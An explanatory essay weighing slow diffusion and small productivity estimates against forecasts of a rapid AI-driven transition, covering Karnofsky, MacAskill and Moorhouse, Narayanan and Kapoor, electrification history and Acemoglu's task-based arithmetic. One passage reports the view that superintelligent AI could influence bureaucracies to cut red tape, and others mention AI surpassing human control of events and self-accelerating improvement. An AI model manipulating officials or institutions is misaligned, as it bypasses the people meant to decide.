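# Slow diffusion and small productivity gains as objections to a rapid AI transition

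## What the rapid-transition argument claims

Some philosophers, forecasters and heads of AI companies hold the influential view that artificial intelligence will compress many decades of technological and social change into about ten years, making the twenty-first century the most important in history. Since 2023, sceptics, many of them economists, have replied that the effects will come slowly even if the technology improves fast. They argue that firms take years to change how they work, that measurable savings are small, and that laboratories, power stations and courts will not speed up to match AI.

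The rapid-transition argument combines two claims. According to the *pivotal-century thesis*, AI makes this century the most important in history because choices people make during it will shape the long-run future. The *compressed transition* is the claim that advanced AI will bring many decades of technological and social change within about ten years. Most writers use the second claim to support the first, but the first could be true without the second, since a transition that takes sixty years may still fall within this century.

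### The most important century

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, set out the pivotal-century thesis in a 2021 series of essays, summarised in *The "most important century" blog post series*. The thesis centres on AI that can do the work of inventing things, which he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He thinks such AI will more likely than not be developed before 2100, and he expects it to lead quickly to a world where humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. In his introduction to the series, *The Most Important Century*, he calls this century "our last chance to shape how that transition happens".

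The argument for a rapid transition draws on the economics of very long-run growth. For most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop accelerated growth. It broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, found that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. AI that could replace human researchers would restore the loop, because extra output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

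*Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* gives two meanings of "most important", with rough odds for each if something like PASTA arrives before 2100. On the more modest meaning, this is the century in which humans have their best opportunity to influence what comes after them. Karnofsky gives that at least a 50% chance. On the grander meaning, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because the civilisations that emerge from the transition could fix their values in place and last for billions of years. He gives that at least a 25% chance. Since he gives PASTA itself better-than-even odds, the unconditional probability of the modest version is more than 25%, though he does not do this calculation and disclaims any precision. He is claiming a chance large enough to deserve far more attention than it gets, not near certainty.

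### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the best-known compressed version of the argument. It argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive "a century in a decade" of technological progress, because the total research effort of AI systems would grow far faster than the human research workforce ever has.

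MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the hundred years from 1925 compressed into ten. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. This pace would be a problem because human thought, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up along with the technology. If everything sped up equally, they point out, the same history would simply happen sooner. Equivalently, one can imagine technology advancing at its old pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

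Their compressed decade begins soon after AI systems match the total research effort of humans, whenever that happens, rather than in 2025. They allow that the extra research might take a few years to produce new technology, and say in a footnote that such a lag would delay the decade without cancelling it. They think an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is more likely than not this century, and that it may well begin within ten years.

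Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower forecast a few months earlier. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century". His forecast period, too, begins only once the technology exists. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at once. He extends the forecast to neuroscience but is more hesitant about economic development. He also rejects the idea that such systems would transform the world in days, and lists things that would slow them, including how fast cells grow and the rules on clinical trials.

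The newest restatement, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), has an even narrower subject, which is whether automating AI research could pack years of AI progress into months or less. It is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests it could. They have more evidence than was available in 2021. At Anthropic, for example, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But they write that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

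### Four premises

Put together, these writings rest on four premises, each of which someone could deny while granting the others.

1. Arrival: AI able to do nearly all work arrives this century.
2. Speed: its effects on technology and society follow quickly.
3. Irreversibility: the choices that people make during the transition are hard to reverse.
4. Influence: action now can change those choices.

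The arrival premise, as stated here, is stronger than Karnofsky, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, need. AI that automates research would be enough to start the process they describe, and the results of that research would then allow other work to be automated, including manual work through robots. It is unclear how much weaker the premise could be, because a good deal of research consists of handling physical things.

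The usual argument for irreversibility is that AI removes forces that have undone bad arrangements in the past. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an automated army and civil service would not refuse, and that a regime could copy its AI systems' values unchanged from one generation to the next, much as religions have preserved their scriptures. Karnofsky adds the case of "digital people", conscious minds in software. If such minds became possible, the first few could copy themselves many times and work faster than ordinary humans could follow, so their starting circumstances might matter for a very long time.

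The argument's defenders are less sure of the influence premise than of the others. Karnofsky wrote that many of the available actions might make things better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. He ended his series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more definite. They argue that because treaties take years to negotiate, the work has to begin before the need is plain. They also argue that some bargains are possible only for a limited time. Two rival powers might each promise to share the gains from advanced AI while neither knows which will develop it first, but the winner would have little reason to make that promise afterwards.

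Slow diffusion and small productivity gains are objections to the speed premise. A sceptic who raises them can accept that machines will one day do nearly everything, and even that they will do so soon.

### Capability, productivity and growth

The dispute starts from the difference between *capability*, what an AI system can do when tested, and *impact*, what changes in the world because people use it. Capability leads to impact through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, including the changes they make to use it well. By early 2025 the best models outscored doctoral-level experts on a well-known set of science questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this did not mean the models were close to replacing those experts at work.

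Economists look for impact mostly in productivity, which they measure in two ways. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It rises when people find better methods, but it also rises when an employer simply buys more equipment for each worker. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) tries to separate the two: it is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In the standard textbook version, output Y depends on capital K, hours of labour L and a multiplier A, which is TFP:

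Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income, often put at about one third. It follows that, for small changes,

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour.

Suppose a bakery buys ovens that raise its capital per hour worked by 30%, and its output per hour rises by 20%. With α at one third, the ovens account for about half of the gain and TFP for the other half. The distinction matters for AI because companies are spending very large sums on data centres, and that spending can raise labour productivity even in years when TFP hardly moves.

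The other thing to have in hand is the arithmetic of compound growth. At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years and grows about 7.2-fold in a century. To fit the same 7.2-fold rise into ten years, income would have to grow by about 22% a year. The answer depends heavily on which quantity one compresses:

| Quantity | Ordinary growth per year | Multiple after a century | Yearly growth needed to do it in ten years |
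|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, on MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline | 1.25% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Income per head in the richest countries | 2% | 7.2 | 22% |
| World output, including population and catch-up growth | 3% | 19 | 34% |

*Explosive growth* is economic growth of roughly 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate in rich countries. Davidson sets his threshold at more than 30% a year for world output, while his colleague Ajeya Cotra used the full 20% to 30% range to define transformative AI. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years.

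No leading economy has sustained growth that fast. But even 2% annual growth is recent and, over the long run, temporary. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that after another 8,200 years at that rate, the economy would have several times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that growth must at some point stop, explode or collapse, though the calculation doesn't show in which century that will happen.

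Much of the argument between the two camps goes wrong by confusing technological progress with growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of what an economy produces). MacAskill and Moorhouse formally define their "century in a decade" as a century of technological improvement at the rate that now yields 1.25% growth a year in total factor productivity (TFP) (the top row of the table). That improvement would raise TFP 3.5-fold, which by itself would raise output per hour 3.5-fold. A rise closer to sevenfold would also require investment in buildings and machines to keep up.

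Even the link between technological progress and TFP is loose. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress as an average across fields, so a great leap in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. They concede in another footnote that TFP does not follow directly from this average, because a sector that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, employed a large share of American workers in 1900. After enormous gains in yield, it now accounts for less than 1% of American GDP, because people did not want to eat many times more food as it got cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore describe the "industrial explosion" they expect to follow in terms of factories, robots and energy, and explicitly not in terms of GDP.

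Others who expect a rapid transition also distinguish economic growth from technological progress. Amodei says he is less confident about economic growth than about invention, and he offers growth of 20% a year in poor countries only as a "dream scenario". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that a frontier economy is unlikely to grow much faster than about 3% a year, but it also predicts an intelligence explosion and faster science. So a forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself contradict a forecast of very fast technological progress.

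### The objections in brief

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a capability has to become a product, win users and change how organisations work before it has much effect, and that these steps take decades. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates a small gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the saving on each. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, economists who study growth, have shown how essential tasks that machines cannot do may hold back total output, however cheap everything else becomes. A physical objection, which both Amodei and Chan and colleagues partly grant, is that experiments, power supply and construction take time that more intelligence cannot remove. The last objection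 concerns law, liability and organisational inertia. Amodei grants some of this too, citing nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

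## From capability to everyday use, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the diffusion objection in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities, and readers have treated the two as opposites ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change most people's work, but they think this will take decades.

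In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. There they reduce the thesis to a long causal chain from a gain in capability to an effect on society. They adapted the chain's four stages from older research on how innovations spread.

### Four stages

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each stage and a way to measure it:

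| Stage | Example | What slows it | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Capable models are still unreliable | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
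| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

The number of papers on AI methods doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress keeps pace. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. The essay cites an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it doesn't depend much on this limit to progress.

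Turning a method into a product is slow because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's more general claim that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles what professionals do. The essay's example of failure in the field is a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

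Developers often learn about such failures only from use, so slow adoption also slows the product's improvement. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within a few hours, while self-driving cars took two decades because their developers could not let them make mistakes freely on public roads. Much of what an AI system would need to know about a workplace is also secret or has never been written down.

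Narayanan and Kapoor sum up early adoption with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They also point to "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

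That last statistic is weaker evidence than they suggest. They report that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that chose the model automatically. So what looked like slow human learning was partly the result of a clumsy product, which OpenAI fixed with one release.

Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is entering workplaces that earlier software has already sped up. They repeatedly find that it helps with steps that were not bottlenecks, while regulation or some other outside constraint still slows the steps that are.

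None of this requires AI progress to stall. When GPT-5 disappointed many people, interest in the essay surged, and the authors warned that their new sympathisers might have misunderstood it. They predict that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They say the same of AI that improves its own design, since a better design does not remove obstacles outside the system. However, they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems reach that point.

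This makes the thesis awkward to test. The authors admit that many readers find it almost tautological, and hardly any laboratory result could count against it. They also call it "as much a prescription as a prediction", which means that some of the slowness is advice. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge of every diagnosis is following their recommendation as well as confirming their forecast. (They make a separate case about safety, that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and a reader can accept either case without the other.)

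### Forty years of electric motors

The best-known historical evidence for long lags is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network.

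At that date, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920. By 1929, electric motors made up about 78% of capacity, 45 years after a factory first used one.

The delay had a lot to do with the shape of the buildings. A steam-powered plant ran all its machines from one large engine, through belts that moved at a single speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and managers put machines where the belts could reach them. At first, owners who electrified only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. The plant could then spread out over one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

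Factory owners waited because it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked, as David explains in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please! The productivity gains arrived in the 1920s, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

### What an average lag of 45 years means

Electrification is only one case. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than old ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization and got an average of 41 years. Some of their estimates:

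| Technology | Starting date | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These averages give the diffusion objection only limited support, because they describe how long a technology took to reach a typical country, poor countries included. For electricity, the fastest tenth of countries had lags of 19 years or less. The sceptics' claim about AI is mostly about how long firms in the leading countries need to reorganise once they have the technology. The history of the electric motor is more relevant to that claim.

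How fast a technology seems to spread also depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, but 4G from its commercial launch. AI's spread looks slow when measured from the neural networks of the 1950s and very fast when measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Extending the trend to 2022 gives two different estimates of the lag, and neither deserves much weight. In advanced economies, the estimated lag is about 0.7% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which implies a lag of about ten years for a 2022 invention. The line that Fink and colleagues fit to inventions after 1990 implies about one year, but it rests on 12 observations, all of mobile networks.

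The 4G figure has another flaw, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan. It measures deployment rather than use, because it counts everyone who lives within range of a 4G network. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies averaged only 53% of the intensity of use in advanced ones. For inventions made before 1990, that gap was wider for the newer technologies, even though they had arrived sooner.

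### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also lag behind real change for an accounting reason. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), which is about *general-purpose technologies*. These technologies, such as electricity, are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. To get much out of one, a firm has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and put its data in order. National accounts treat most of that effort as a running cost, although it is an investment.

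Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces output worth 100. It moves ten of them from their normal work for a year to redesign how the firm operates. Sales fall to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured labour productivity drops by 10%. But the firm also produced know-how worth 10, which isn't measured, so its true output was still 100. The next year all 100 people return to normal work and, because of the redesign, produce 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, although true output rose by only a fifth. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, forming a J shape.

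For total factor productivity the relation is roughly:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − i × growth of unmeasured investment + k × growth of the unmeasured capital stock

Here i is the ratio of unmeasured investment to measured output, and k is the share of output earned by accumulated know-how. Early on, firms increase this investment quickly but have little know-how to earn from, so the statistics understate progress. The statistics overstate progress later, when the investment levels off and the know-how adds to output.

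Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that, if the intangible investments that accompany computer hardware and software were counted, the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure. For software, the effect was still under way decades after firms began buying it.

The J-curve gives sceptics a reason to expect delay, because the redesign takes time and people. It also takes away one of their arguments, since productivity figures would be flat early in a large transformation as well as if the technology did very little. Telling the two apart requires evidence that firms are making the hidden investments.

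### Does the analogy with electricity hold?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, and his colleagues argue that the pace of change depends on the most aggressive adopters. They think Narayanan and Kapoor have drawn their history only from the most cautious ones. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract worth millions, connect the software to its records and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type a question. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should.

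Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures presumably differ because the researchers asked different groups and defined clinical decisions differently. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed what a doctor did.

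The two sides disagree less about history than it first appears. AI Futures Project argues that AI is general and human-like enough to slot into existing jobs, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so firms don't have to rebuild as factories did for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people now get new capabilities instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Part of the delay in adopting electricity does seem irrelevant to AI, because factory owners were waiting for buildings to wear out, while a chatbot runs on computers that firms already have. But the big gains from electricity came from rearranging the work, and slotting AI into existing jobs sounds a lot like replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the work arranged as before.

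On behalf of those who expect a fast transition, Second Thoughts suggests two ways AI might shorten even that step. AI might adapt itself to the job, which no motor could do. Or new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and drive out older ones, as Uber did while disregarding taxi laws. Both are plausible, and the second has happened before, though it tends to take years because a new firm needs customers, staff and capital before it can displace anyone.

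AI Futures Project also disputes the speed limits on product development. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, self-driving cars needed two decades of trials because their software learned inefficiently from experience, and later AI might learn more efficiently. This is a good reply about products, but it applies much less to the adaptation stage, where legislatures and management boards are slow to learn.

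The reply that matters more for the compressed transition is that, in the *AI 2027* scenario, only three groups need to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone. Chan and colleagues report a jump in AI-written code at Anthropic, which shows how fast adoption can be at such a company. So slow adoption by dentists and insurers would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that whatever the laboratories produce still has to pass through the remaining stages before it changes much. AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help with that too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is the least supported step in its argument, since it assumes that officials and voters would cooperate.

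### Lag or missing capability?

Some people who expect enormous effects from AI also reject the idea of a long lag, but draw a different conclusion from today's slow uptake. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He thinks firms have not adopted AI more widely because the models can't yet do the work.

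Patel borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants find jobs and become useful quickly, without anyone redesigning the economy for them. An AI system that matched a skilled worker would be even easier to bring into a company. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who found a good one could copy it, avoiding the usual risk of hiring the wrong person. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on such a system. Yet Patel estimated that the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low.

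Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point because a job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and from day to day. People learn to make them from a few words of feedback, but nobody will build a training pipeline for each one.

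If Patel is right, the slow uptake so far is almost no evidence of how fast AI that could really substitute for workers would spread. The sceptic's objection would then apply to the arrival premise rather than the speed premise. Patel expects such AI within a decade or two and thinks people underestimate how large its effects will be.

His argument has two weak points. The first is that contracts, licences and courts were made for human beings, so an immigrant can sign a document or take the blame for a mistake in a way that AI systems can't, however capable they are. The second is that revenue is a weaker test than it sounds. If several companies sell equally good AI workers, competition will push the price down towards the cost of computing, and the companies' revenue could stay far below the wages their systems replace. Revenue has risen quickly in any case. Benjamin Todd (October 2026),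 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is still hundreds of times smaller than the world's pay for knowledge work.

The two explanations also overlap. When a model does a task well four times out of five, Patel calls the model incapable of the job, while Narayanan and Kapoor call this a capability without a reliable product. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how well AI does whole pieces of paid work.

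The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

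The early score supports Patel's explanation. When he wrote, an agent failed on 39 projects out of 40, so slow diffusion isn't needed to explain why clients hired people instead. The new score is harder to interpret. The best agent now succeeds on two projects in five, so a client still has to check everything it produces, but it is clearly worth trying on a cheap project. Adoption should also lag least in freelance work, because the client writes a brief and receives a finished file, and nobody has to reorganise a company. Patel's explanation would gain support if agents' share of that market rose about as fast as their scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor's would if the share stayed small while the scores approached 100%.

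Freelance briefs leave out the knowledge that people acquire inside an organisation, which is what Patel cares about most. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, came closer to covering it by testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it found that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

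Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on Epoch AI's real tasks Fable averaged 82% of the employee standard and Astra 65%. The benchmark scores did not reflect this large difference in usefulness, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks. The rest of the result fits Patel's view at least as well, because Epoch AI's staff know these systems thoroughly and had every chance to use them, but the quality of the models' work held them back. However, Epoch AI is one small organisation with demanding standards, and many employers would accept lower-quality work.

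### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that capability tests can check. They think AI can far surpass people at few mental tasks besides games like chess, because many others involve too much randomness for anyone to do much better than the best humans already do. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

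The AI Futures Project agreed that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In the 1980s, the best known forecasters were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and better methods of combining forecasts later beat individual superforecasters. At each step, an observer could have mistaken the current best for the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant a fixed limit, since people get better as their data and tools improve, and some of those tools will be AI.

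By late 2026 the prediction still held, but barely. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. In September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won before. The result does not refute the prediction, because winning an open contest is not the same as beating a trained team.

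A closer test is Metaculus's comparison of a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies a tie, since bots should catch up with good human teams but not overtake them. However, a tie could also last for a season or two if the bots were in the process of overtaking the humans. A clear and lasting lead for the bots on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction, provided the human team used only simple tools. If the professionals are allowed to consult the bots, the comparison is much less meaningful, because a team could match the bots by copying their answers.

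## How economists arrive at small productivity gains

Even if firms adopted AI wherever it was profitable, the gain might still be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Rich countries have usually gained more than that in a single year, so on this estimate AI's effect would be hard to see in the statistics.

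Other economists have used nearly the same method and estimated gains ten times as large. The method is simple enough to redo by hand, so readers can find where the difference comes from.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses a *task-based model*, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. To get from savings on single tasks to the whole economy, he relies on a version of a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

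gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of the cost of everything an economy produces, and new software makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce the same goods with 1% fewer resources (5% × 20%), so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1%. If markets are reasonably competitive, the amount firms spend on bookkeeping already reflects how much the rest of the economy depends on it, so economists don't have to trace how cheaper bookkeeping affects the price of each product.

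The theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a product becomes much cheaper, people change how much of it they buy, and its share of the economy changes. The share may grow because customers want far more of the product, or shrink, as farming's share did.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu splits each half of the formula in two, which gives four inputs.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
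|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | Ratings of how much of each work task a language model could do, made in 2023 |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53% | Industry data |

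The first two numbers multiply to 4.6% of the economy, and the last two multiply to a cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

The 27% comes from two experiments, which measured productivity gains of 14% for customer-service staff and 40% for people doing professional writing. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined.

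Many papers give his estimate as 0.07 percentage points a year, which comes from the April 2024 draft. That draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a total of 0.71%. The draft put labour's share at 57%, and the published total implies the slightly lower figure in the table.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. A call centre finds out quickly whether an answer solved the customer's problem, so software can learn from thousands of examples of success. A doctor treating a persistent cough has to weigh the patient's history and may never find out whether the treatment worked. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on tasks like the doctor's, so he lowers his upper estimate to 0.53%.

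GDP should rise by more than TFP, since firms that become more productive also buy more equipment. Dividing the two TFP figures by a labour share of 57% gives a rise in GDP of about 0.9% to 1.2% over the decade. Acemoglu raises the estimate to about 1.6% if AI sets off a bigger investment boom.

He makes one assumption that is generous to AI, which is that within ten years firms will automate every task where doing so is profitable. His result therefore does not depend on long lags like those in the history of electricity.

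### Where other economists disagree

The four inputs require a lot of judgement, and economists disagree most about the first, how much of the economy is exposed. Arnon (2025) wrote *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The analysis starts from the same 2023 ratings as Acemoglu but finds that 40% of the economy is exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure.

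The gap comes mostly from how the two economists read one scale. The researchers who made the ratings sorted tasks into five bands by whether AI could do none of the task, up to half, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. For convenience, they also scored the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he took the middle band to contain tasks that AI could only half do. He dropped that band because he counts a task as exposed only if AI can do more than half of it. Arnon keeps the band and assumes AI can do 70% of each task in it.

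Arnon's reading fits the original definitions, so Acemoglu's figure looks too low here. But a firm probably saves less on a task when a person still has to do 30% of it, and Arnon applies the same 23% and a similar saving to every band. Doubling the exposed share may therefore overcorrect.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts exposure higher, at 60%. That number comes from a study that used a much looser measure, rating the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks people do, and did not weight its results by GDP. The paper combines the 60% with savings from experiments in which researchers had picked tasks that suited AI, so its estimate is probably too favourable.

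Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23% comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of computer-vision tasks in which AI would save American firms money at current costs. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this number for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that if costs fall at about that rate, AI will be profitable in roughly 50% of the tasks within ten years, and if costs fall by 50% a year, in roughly 80%. Computer vision may also be a poor guide to chatbots, since a firm often has to build a vision system for one particular use, while a single chatbot can serve thousands of uses.

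The economists' estimates of the savings are closer together. Aghion and Bunel use 40%, because they include the experiment with programmers and put the customer-service gain at about 25%, the level it reached after a few months. Arnon averages seven studies to get 25% and assumes the figure will rise to 40% over several decades.

Aghion and Bunel's numbers give 60% × 50% × 40% × 57%, or 6.8% over ten years, about 0.68 percentage points a year. Nearly all of the tenfold difference from Acemoglu's draft comes from tripling exposure, roughly doubling the profitable share, and raising the saving by half. When they use the lowest and highest values in the literature for every input, the result ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the very bottom.

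Economists at the OECD changed the formula as well as the numbers. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues treat a 30% gain on a task as a saving on all the inputs to that task, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Counting all the inputs nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's method, which applies the saving only to wages.

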